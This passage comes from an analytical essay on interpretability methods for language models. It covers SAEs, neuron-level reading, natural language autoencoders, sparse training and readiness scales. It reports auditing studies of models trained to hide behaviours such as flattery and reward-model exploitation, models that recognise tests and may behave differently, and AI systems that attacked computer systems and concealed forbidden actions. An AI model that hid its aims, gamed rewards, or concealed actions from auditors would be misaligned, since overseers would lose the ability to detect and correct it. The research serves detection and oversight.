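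They then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This more than doubled the average steering score on all three models, but the correlation with clarity fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some of the gain may be luck, because they tested several groups of features and kept the best one for each SAE. Even so, someone who chooses an SAE for its readable features has little reason to expect better steering.

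### Discovering concepts nobody specified

In all these tests, the researchers chose a concept first and then looked for it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts that a researcher could not have specified in advance. In a study led by Movva, researchers used an SAE to find features of news headlines that predicted how many readers would click. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, including asking a language model directly, and raters found them more helpful.

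In their other main example, Anthropic researchers used a closely related method to study a model writing a couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Further experiments confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. A probe for "rabbit" could have found the same thing, but only if someone had thought to train one.

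Peng and colleagues also explain why flawed features do less harm in discovery than in detection. Once an SAE has suggested that headlines about protests attract readers, a researcher can label the headlines and test that hypothesis without the SAE, whereas a detector that misses some cases has no such follow-up check.

Discovery also needs baselines. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provided some in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses about its behaviour.

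With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target's internals, by having a second model write many varied texts for the target to continue. The SAE tool, which listed the most active features on 50 general prompts, gave little benefit on any type of model, while some newer tools for reading activations helped on some types.

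This is the most direct evidence here against the defence, though the agent's limitations may partly explain the result. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could find relevant evidence without helping the agent, because the agent used the tools too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. A skilled person might learn more from the same list of features.

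### Evidence against SAEs or against interpretability

Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected to the conclusions DeepMind's team drew from its experiment. In his view, poor reconstruction and blurred features are evidence against SAEs specifically. But if a tool that involves no interpretability does a job better, he argues, people need interpretability as a whole less than they thought, at least for that job. He counts linear probes as such tools when researchers use them only as classifiers and learn nothing from the direction they find.

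Marks also doubted that even a perfect SAE would have won DeepMind's test, because a classifier limited to a few true concepts won't necessarily generalise better. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that harmful intent matters in practice, and that a large performance gap suggests the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Both points are reasonable. The test is good evidence about which tool to use for monitoring, but weaker evidence about how well SAEs describe a model.

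Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in a case between detection and discovery, where people know which concept worries them but have no data that isolate it. He and his colleagues used SAE features to stop a biography classifier from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well too. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, but did not accept that this undermined the general argument.

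### From a lost comparison to a kind of obstacle

The linear probe's score of 0.999 shows that no proven limit prevents detecting harmful intent in prompts like these, because the information is in the activations and a simple tool can read it. The score doesn't explain why the SAEs failed. Smith and colleagues considered several possible reasons, which correspond to different obstacles.

| Possible reason | Kind of obstacle | How to test it |
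|---|---|---|
| The dictionary lacks some of the relevant features | Engineering, if more features would supply them | Compare dictionaries of different sizes |
| The SAE learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form | Engineering if a known design corrects this, otherwise a missing principle | Compare designs on the same task |
| The model has no simple equivalent of what people call harmful intent | Possibly none, because the SAE may describe the model correctly | Predict what the model will do instead of how people label the prompt |

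Kantamneni and colleagues ran versions of the first two tests on their own datasets. The results changed little with the SAE's design or the size of its dictionary, which ranged from about 16,000 features to 1 million. This counts against the idea that more computing power would be enough, although a much larger dictionary or a new design might still help. The steering results give more support to the claim that the obstacles are engineering, since Wang and colleagues more than doubled the scores by choosing features differently, without retraining any SAE.

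A method can also lose to a cheaper one for years and still work in the end, as extreme ultraviolet lithography did. A forecaster should therefore check whether the claim is that SAEs will work or that they will be worth using.

For the claim about hidden aims, the linear probe is a weaker alternative to SAEs than these results suggest, because it needs labelled examples, which are missing for aims that arise naturally. On AuditBench, which is closer to that problem, the SAEs did worse than tools that needed no access to the model's activations.

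## Ask whether the limit belongs to the method or to the goal

If dictionary learning can't reach a goal, another method still might, as statistical programs did for translation after rule-based ones had failed. A forecaster therefore needs to know which obstacles are specific to dictionary learning and which affect every method. By late 2026 researchers had also tried reading neurons directly, translating activations into English, and training models to be easier to read.

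### Reading the neurons directly

Dictionaries became popular because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Much of the evidence for that came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Cammarata and his colleagues had once found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. For his October 2026 essay, Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements in network design, keeping the same size and training images. This time, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

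He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons makes networks combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron, the smallest versions should have done this the most. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars.

Cammarata's evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

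Much depends on what counts as one meaning for a neuron. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata considers this ordinary growth from one idea to a related one, but a stricter judge could count two meanings. He acknowledges that the 90% figure changes with such choices and with how weak an activation one counts, and he advises against being too confident in it.

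Other researchers had already begun to return to neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE features do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons predict anything. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which routes each token to a few groups of neurons called experts.

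AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. A second model, given only the description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Its token-by-token predictions of the neuron's activity repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Text written from the descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Random text is an easy comparison, so the last two results are more impressive than the first. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated meanings.

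They also found that most neurons matter little on any given token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. But a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute. In the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, a 2.9% rise would fall between a version equivalent to training with 82% of the original compute and one equivalent to training with 27%. The conversion from loss to compute may be quite different for a model 500 times larger.

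inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting under a pseudonym, checked whether this sparsity holds elsewhere. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed per token. Within each family of ordinary models, without experts, the share fell as the models grew, but the number rose:

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
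|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries used fewer than 300 features per token for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The comparison is rough, because those dictionaries left out up to 35% of the variance and described a different part of the model. But using neurons avoids missing features only by making the description much longer.

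Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), asked in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* what text Goodfire had used. People want interpretability mainly for situations nobody foresaw, so this critic would test the descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. An explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Unfamiliar text is a practical concern, since the SAE probes in Google DeepMind's test did well on familiar kinds of prompt and distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

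Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, so evidence from outside the company is especially useful. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring Goodfire or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### From named neurons to explained computations

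Some of that evidence came in November 2026 from two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme. Most earlier work described a neuron by the text that activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what the neuron contributes:

contribution = a × w

The neuron multiplies a fixed direction, w, by its activation, a, and adds the result to the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Anthropic's J-lens, which translates directions in the residual stream into the concepts they represent, was used to put w into words.

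One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". The neuron looks muddled if judged only by its inputs, and an automated description of when it is active didn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

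Knowing that a neuron adds "John" doesn't explain how the model arrived at John as the answer. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. An explanation would have to show how they combine. There are also a lot of neurons to cover. At one description per second, it would take 79 hours to read about the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model uses for a single token.

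Cammarata proposes having AI agents run experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale people can't manage. This could turn much of the work into engineering, if the agents know what they are looking for. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) doubts that anyone does. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius set out to describe how training favours some circuits over others, but came to think that the harder problem is to say what a circuit is and where one ends. If so, we could label every neuron and still lack a principle for identifying circuits.

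Neurons are also only one part of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, partly agrees with Cammarata. She expects little superposition in neurons, because the interference would create too much noise, but thinks the residual stream, which connects the neurons, does compress many features into few dimensions. If she is right, researchers who read neurons directly would still need a way to separate the features in the residual stream.

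Most tools for reading that stream assume that features are directions that add together and keep their meaning at any strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found one direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on its strength. He also found two directions that steer towards different tasks on their own but towards an unrelated task when added together. Chris Olah had warned that researchers would have to start over if the assumption failed altogether.

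Hewitt's results don't go that far. He searched for directions with these properties, and a model may never use such directions in ordinary operation. He also accepts that simple steering and linear probes often work well. But the results are good evidence that researchers can't infer a direction's meaning at one strength from its effect at another.

Neurons have a practical advantage over SAEs because nobody has to train a dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose the neurons. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

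SAEs also lost to trained classifiers, but the result for neurons suggests that the SAEs' defects were not the whole reason, as Samuel Marks had suspected.

### Translating activations into English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimizes

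L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation, V(h) is the verbalizer's text and R turns the text back into an activation. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

The verbalizer produces nonsense without preparation, so the researchers first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this, the pair explained 30–40% of the variance, and further training raised that to 60–80%. The formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable.

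The method nevertheless produced useful leads during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's text described the user as a native Russian speaker well before any Russian appeared in the answer. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language.

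In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's output suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result, and a separate method that traces the influence of SAE features supported this. This is a small explanation, unlike a neuron's name, because it describes steps in order and how they produced the answer.

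The researchers also tested whether changing the NLA's text changes the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit-related words in the text with mouse-related ones, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

Auditors especially want to know whether a model represents a test as a test, because it may behave better when it does. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA's text indicated this in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model's answers never mentioned being tested. The rate for real coding sessions was 4%, which came from two conversations about designing evaluations. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same. However, on a test involving blackmail, the NLA's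 text showed less awareness of being tested than the model's answers did, partly because the researchers checked only 50 tokens in each long answer.

The most demanding trial used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden aim. Researchers had trained it on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents with an NLA could trace the behaviour to its cause without access to the training data, but SAEs didn't reliably help them.

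This trial was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the researchers chose a layer where earlier work had found a relevant feature. An NLA for a later layer did not mention reward models. As in a real audit, the verbalizer was a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained knowledge of the invented documents. That makes it harder to tell whether the text came from the activation or from that knowledge.

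### How much of the text is true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA outputs often contain made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one output included a specific source that wasn't in the text. Claims about the general theme were more reliable, as were claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A separate language model, given only an NLA's text, picked the true continuation of a passage out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time. Yet 76–93% of the claims in the NLAs' texts contradicted the passage or had no support in it. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas in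 Anthropic's tests on Claude models the rate of false claims had stayed roughly flat.

The two results are compatible because a false statement can still help to identify an activation. One passage gave a singer's real surname as Grizzell. The NLA produced "Ellis", "Gellell" and "Ellzell". All three are wrong, but the last two are similar enough to the real name that they may have helped the reconstructor. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether the text contains enough information, not whether it describes the activation faithfully.

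The opposite can also happen, so that a true and informative statement earns no reward. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The text "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four. But left and right average to zero, and the reconstructor's best expected error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the text. It equals 2 with or without the word "horizontal". Lek and colleagues changed the training to reward this kind of partial information. The new version remained about as informative and slowed the growth of unsupported claims, but it did not eliminate them.

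The 76–93% figure probably overstates how often NLAs are wrong about the model, because Lek and colleagues checked claims against the passage. In the audit of Opus 4.6, the useful part was "The user is a native Russian speaker", which this check would have counted as unsupported. The claims that matter most for safety are often about something the text doesn't contain, and nobody has an independent record of a model's internal states to check them against.

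Some researchers avoid this by pursuing a narrower goal. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) first recovers the source text from an activation, then has a separate model answer questions about that text. This improved recovery of a passage's gist by up to 17.1 percentage points over the best alternative. The method makes errors easier to catch, but it only tests what the model read and doesn't test how the model used it.

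### Building models that are easier to read

Researchers can train models that are easier to read instead of finding a better way to read existing ones. In November 2025, Leo Gao and others at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. During training, they forced most of a small model's weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest versions, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then removed everything the model didn't need for a given task.

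One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this is short enough to follow completely. Early neurons detect a quotation mark and whether it is single or double. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching one. The researchers checked that this circuit could do the task alone and that the model failed without it. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

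A sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability. If the price of computing halved every two years, it would take 13 to 20 years for a sparse model to cost what an equally capable ordinary model costs today, and ordinary models would improve in the meantime. Larger sparse models offered a better tradeoff between ability and clarity, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, which has been tried only in a preliminary way, might avoid the extra computing, but it would again require evidence that the readable copy matches the original.

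The following table shows what happens to the obstacles of dictionary learning on each route.

| Obstacle for dictionaries | Neurons | NLAs | Sparse-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the activation is missing | Gone, but the description becomes very long | Remains, with 20–40% of the variance unexplained | Gone |
| Several descriptions fit equally well | Gone for the neurons, but not for their labels | Remains | Smaller, because few connections are left to explain |
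| No agreed test of a true description | Remains | Remains, and is worse | Largely solved for small tasks |
| No account of the whole model | Remains | Remains | Remains beyond small tasks |

For the second row, Lek and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well but produced texts that differed in plausibility. SAEs vary with the random seed in a very similar way.

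The error floor belongs to the method, since two of the routes don't have it. Every attempt to explain a large model already in use lacks an agreed test and faces the step from parts to the whole, which suggests that these problems come with the goal. Training sparse models works better mainly because it changes the goal from explaining an existing model to building an explainable one. Drexler's protein engineers changed their goal in a similar way.

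These results also affect how a forecaster should score the 2023 claim. If an NLA learned to expose hidden aims reliably, interpretability would have reached one of its main goals by a method other than enlarging the 2023 dictionaries.

### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind announced its turn away from full reverse-engineering in December 2025. Nanda, Smith and colleagues recommended choosing a measurable task related to safety, starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing more complicated ones only if those fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering dealt with the model's awareness of being tested more effectively than complex methods did.

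Nanda had been blunter that July, saying in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give robust guarantees, but he was still hopeful about a more modest aim. In Wiblin's summary of the interview, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, alongside other techniques. A method that did this could still miss a hidden aim.

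In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, the team had shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research.

His reasons are about need rather than failure. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written text may miss more. Investigators also wanted to know what had gone on inside Claude and other AI systems when they attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

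A supporter of the engineering claim can accept these reasons as stated, because such reasons delay many sound projects. Few people understand the inside of a language model, and a team that must investigate incidents this month has less time for a project that may take years, even one that is certain to succeed.

Nanda's remarks are harder to reconcile with the claim, because he gave up on full understanding after seeing how messy models are. Anthropic's decision is weaker evidence against it. A complete account of a model would help with every purpose Lindsey lists, so the project would have met its researchers' new standard if they had expected a full decomposition within 18 months. The shift suggests that they didn't expect one soon, but it doesn't show whether they expected to need a new idea or just much more work. Difficulty probably explains most of DeepMind's change, and urgency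 at least as much of Anthropic's.

The new strategies also affect the evidence that forecasters will have. If fewer people now work towards full decomposition, a lack of progress by 2027 will be weaker evidence that it is impossible. In a comment on Nanda, Smith and colleagues' post, one reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before working them out. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that interpretability requires extra resources that competing tools don't, so work survives by scoring well rather than by producing understanding.

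### The case against the goal

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should not have pursued full decomposition at all. They say language models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. A model can take up a terabyte, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out nearly all of it. If a few simple rules could reproduce what the model does, programmers could have written them without training a network.

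Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with the field's record. For example, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions, and their explanation held only partly when the researchers changed the format of the questions. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather work from the top down, by finding and controlling broad patterns in a model's activations, as meteorologists study storms without following every molecule.

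The argument is strong against the hope that one person could hold a whole model in mind, but weaker against a description that people consult one part at a time. No engineer understands every line of a large operating system, yet engineers can trace a fault in it. A supporter can also point out that AI agents could read descriptions far too long for people. But programmers divide an operating system into parts so that they can understand each one separately, and training puts no comparable pressure on a model to keep its parts separate.

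Many uses of interpretability don't require a full account either. In his 2025 essay arguing for ambitious interpretability, Amodei noted that lenders can't use models nobody can see inside for mortgage decisions, because the law requires them to explain those decisions. A true account of why the model refused one applicant would be enough for that, even if the rest of the model remained unexplained. But the lender would need some way to tell it from the plausible but false accounts that NLAs also produce.

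## Grade maturity with readiness levels

Interpretability research could produce an explanation of a single mortgage refusal, an alarm for harmful prompts and a full account of a model, but researchers are much closer to some of these than to others. Engineers in aerospace and defence grade such differences with technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1, for an observed basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in operation.

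NASA introduced readiness levels because its researchers and mission planners disagreed about when a technology was ready. Stanley Sadin, a NASA researcher, devised a seven-level scale in 1974, but the levels were not formally defined until 1989. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) set out nine levels with examples. The US Department of Defense has required the scale in its new procurement programmes since 2001, and oil, power and electronics companies use it too.

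The table combines Mankins's levels with the evidence required in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*. A breadboard is a rough assembly of parts for testing.

| Level | What developers have achieved | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported basic principles | A peer-reviewed publication |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or application | A written description of its feasibility and benefit |
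| 3 | Proved the critical function by analysis and experiment | Results that confirm predictions of key parameters |
| 4 | Validated a component or breadboard in the laboratory | Tests that agree with predictions, and a definition of the relevant environment |
| 5 | Validated a component or breadboard in a relevant environment | Tests that agree with predictions, and a definition of what scaling up requires |
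| 6 | Demonstrated a model or prototype in a relevant environment | Tests that agree with predictions |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in the operational environment | Tests that agree with predictions |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it through tests | Tests that verify predictions |
| 9 | Operated the actual system successfully on missions | Records of mission results |

GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) illustrates the scale with an aircraft radio. The radio reaches level 3 when analysis and tests of a few elements, such as a circuit, support the idea. It reaches level 5 when hand-built versions of all its basic parts work together. At level 6, a generic model works in the laboratory, and at level 7, one works aboard a substitute aircraft. At level 8, the radio works in its intended cockpit alongside the other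 equipment, and it reaches level 9 after several successful test missions.

The scale has no firm line between science and engineering. NASA says that in aeronautics, a technology usually moves from fundamental research to systems research at level 3 or 4.

From level 3 to level 8, developers must show results that agree with predictions. Interpretability researchers have few such predictions because they have no theory for estimating, for example, how well a given dictionary should detect deception. An assessor who applied NASA's wording strictly would grade most of the field no higher than level 2. A higher grade would require accepting a substitute for agreement with predictions, such as good results on unfamiliar data.

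### What the levels predict

GAO studied 19 technologies from five weapon programmes and four from commercial firms. The Comanche helicopter started with key technologies at readiness levels 3 to 5, and its cost grew by 101% and its schedule by 120%. BAT, an anti-tank weapon whose technologies started at levels 2 and 3, cost 88% more than planned and took 62% longer. A Hughes satellite with a solar array at level 6 and a Ford Jaguar with two technologies at level 8 had no overruns.

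This comparison probably makes the scale look better than it is. GAO chose the firms for their success, and managers assigned the levels in retrospect, when many of them knew how the projects had gone. The Comanche also suffered from changes to its scope and funding. Comparing technologies within that programme is more convincing, because they all faced the same changes. The rotor and engine, which started at level 5, contributed little to the overruns. The avionics and infrared sensor, which started at level 3, had not passed level 5 about ten years later.

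*Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) cites a larger study, of 62 US defence programmes, that found a similar pattern. Programmes that had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished practically on time and on budget. In the others, development costs grew by 32% on average and the schedule slipped by 20 months.

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, analysed 28 NASA programmes. Those that started at level 4 took 78% longer than planned on average. The average delay was 57% at level 5, 20% at level 6, 19% at level 7 and 7% at level 8. They fitted the curve

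s = 8.29 e^(−0.56T)

where T is the level and s is the average delay as a fraction of the planned time. On this curve, each extra level cuts the expected delay by about 43%.

They also calculated how much spare time a manager should add to a plan. For a one-in-five chance of overrunning, the formula is

margin = μ + 0.84σ

where μ is the average delay and σ is the spread, which they took to be a quarter of the range from the shortest delay to the longest. At level 6, μ is about 29% and σ about 17%, so the margin is 43%. The factor of 0.84 assumes that delays follow a bell curve. If a few programmes run extremely late, as often happens, the margin is too small.

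The curve fits the five averages well, with an R² of 0.94, which means that it explains 94% of the variation among them. But individual programmes differed much more, and at every level at least one finished almost on time. Edmund Conrow, a specialist in project risk, replied in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (2011). According to *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014), his own analysis of NASA data gave an R² of only 0.26.

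El-Khoury and Kenley also examined how long 19 aeronautical technologies at NASA had taken to climb the scale. The remaining time to level 9 had a standard deviation of more than 10 years for technologies at level 5 or below, and 5.6 years from level 6. Most of that drop comes from a single case, the tiltrotor aircraft, which took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6, so the drop is weak evidence for the common advice to wait for level 6 or 7 before building a product.

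Their other finding is more useful for interpretability. Technologies that moved quickly through the first levels tended to stay fast up to level 5, but their early speed did not predict how long the last three steps would take. One possible reason is that a technology often passes from a research laboratory to a different organisation after level 6. The sample includes only technologies that reached at least level 6, so we can't tell from it how many never got that far.

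### What a level leaves out

A readiness level describes what developers have achieved, not how hard the next step is. El-Khoury and Kenley note that a technology at level 6 may still need long and costly development, while one at level 2 may be easy to develop further. Extreme ultraviolet lithography had a working prototype in 2001, which would have put it at about level 5 or 6. That grade would not have indicated how long the weak light source would delay production.

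*Research & Development Degree of Difficulty (R&D3)* (Mankins, 1998) proposed a second scale to fill this gap and illustrated it partly with radio devices for new frequencies.

| Difficulty | Example | Approaches needed | Chance of success in a normal research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A frequency between those of existing devices | One, for a short time | 99% |
| II | A significantly different frequency, within reach of similar devices | One, early enough to switch if it fails | 90% |
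| III | A frequency that differs by a factor of about 5 and needs new devices | At least two | 80% |
| IV | A frequency that differs by factors of 10 and needs other new components too | Several | 50% |
| V | A goal that needs a breakthrough in physics, chemistry or another science | Basic research before anyone can refine a design | 10–20% |

In *Using the Advancement Degree of Difficulty as an input to Risk Management* (2008), James Bilbro, a consultant, uses a finer, nine-level scale based on whether the developers have done anything similar before. At levels 1 and 2, the item already exists and needs minor or major changes. At level 3, it is new but well within their experience. It resembles their earlier work in all areas at level 4, in all critical areas at level 5, and in only some critical areas at levels 6 and 7. Two parallel approaches are enough at level 6, but level 7 requires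 more. At level 8, the item resembles earlier work only in the broadest sense, and at level 9, the developers need basic research before they can define a feasible approach. Bilbro puts the risk at 0% for level 1, 50% for level 6 and 90% for level 9.

Assessors apply Bilbro's scale to every component and ask whether the developers have the people, skills and tools to design, make, test and operate it. Grading each component is more informative than giving the whole project one grade, but neither Bilbro nor Mankins gives data to support the percentages, so they are better read as rough labels than as measured frequencies.

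The claim that only engineering remains is about difficulty, not readiness. A technology at readiness level 2 with difficulty II would fit the claim, because everyone knows how to start building it even though nobody has. One at level 6 with difficulty V would contradict it, since finishing the work requires a principle nobody has found. The US Defense Acquisition University (DAU) makes a similar distinction with a five-step scale that runs from "Well Within" through "Pushing the Science" to "Breakthrough Required". None of these scales has a separate grade for lacking a measure of success, because they are all based on the assumption that developers will recognise success.

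### How people assign the levels

Olechowski and colleagues interviewed employees at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google, and identified 15 problems with readiness levels in practice. For example, the scale is imprecise, and assessors judge subjectively and usually grade each component alone, although many failures happen where components meet. A systems engineer at Alstom, which makes power equipment, said that a technology isn't ready "unless it integrates with what's around it".

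Interpretability has the same problem with integration. A tool may find relevant evidence that an auditor can't use, as some did on AuditBench.

Project managers often want one number for a whole system, so they average the levels of its parts. Dubos and colleagues weighted each part's level by its cost and rounded the result down. El-Khoury and Kenley object that the numbers only show an order, so one could replace them with letters, and nobody can average letters. Conrow tried to solve this by asking experts to compare the levels in pairs, and fitted their answers with

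adjusted level = 0.346 + 0.012T³

By this formula, level 6 is about a third as mature as level 9, and level 3 is less than a tenth as mature. But El-Khoury and Kenley doubt that experts can say what it means for one technology to be 2.5 times as mature as another.

GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) still recommends the levels, but acknowledges that no process for assigning them is widely accepted and that different professions get different results. It adds that a readiness assessment doesn't measure risk, though it can identify gaps in the evidence that a risk analysis should consider. *A Comprehensive Review and Analysis of Maturity Assessment Approaches* (Azizian, Sarkani and Mazzuchi, 2009) says a level captures only a small part of what decision-makers need. In a separate study, which Olechowski and colleagues cite, the same three researchers found no significant correlation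 between whether a programme held a formal assessment and how well it performed.

In *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale*, Malcolm Townes rewrote the definitions so that different assessors would be more likely to agree. He ran a pilot study to test whether they do. Such a test would have been useful decades earlier, because the scale informs multimillion-dollar decisions.

Mankins also warned that an upgrade doesn't keep the old version's level. A new engine for an existing rocket is graded on its own tests. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a tool that worked on one model may need new tests on the next. If the new model reasons differently or has a different structure, the tool could drop several levels even though the tool itself hasn't changed.

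### Versions of the scale for AI

In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Lavin and colleagues adapted the scale to software that learns from data. They added a level 0 for work that comes before any data. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) summarises this work as reading the literature, building the mathematics and sketching algorithms on a whiteboard. A team must pass a review to move up a level. It also records its progress on a standard card and completes an ethics checklist.

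Lavin and colleagues give a system the level of its least mature part, because a well-tested model is of little use if the data pipeline that feeds it is still experimental. A tool for auditing models has at least three parts: a method for reading activations, a person or agent who interprets the output, and a way to check whether the interpretation is true. Under this rule, a better reading method wouldn't raise the tool's level if the check were still the least mature part.

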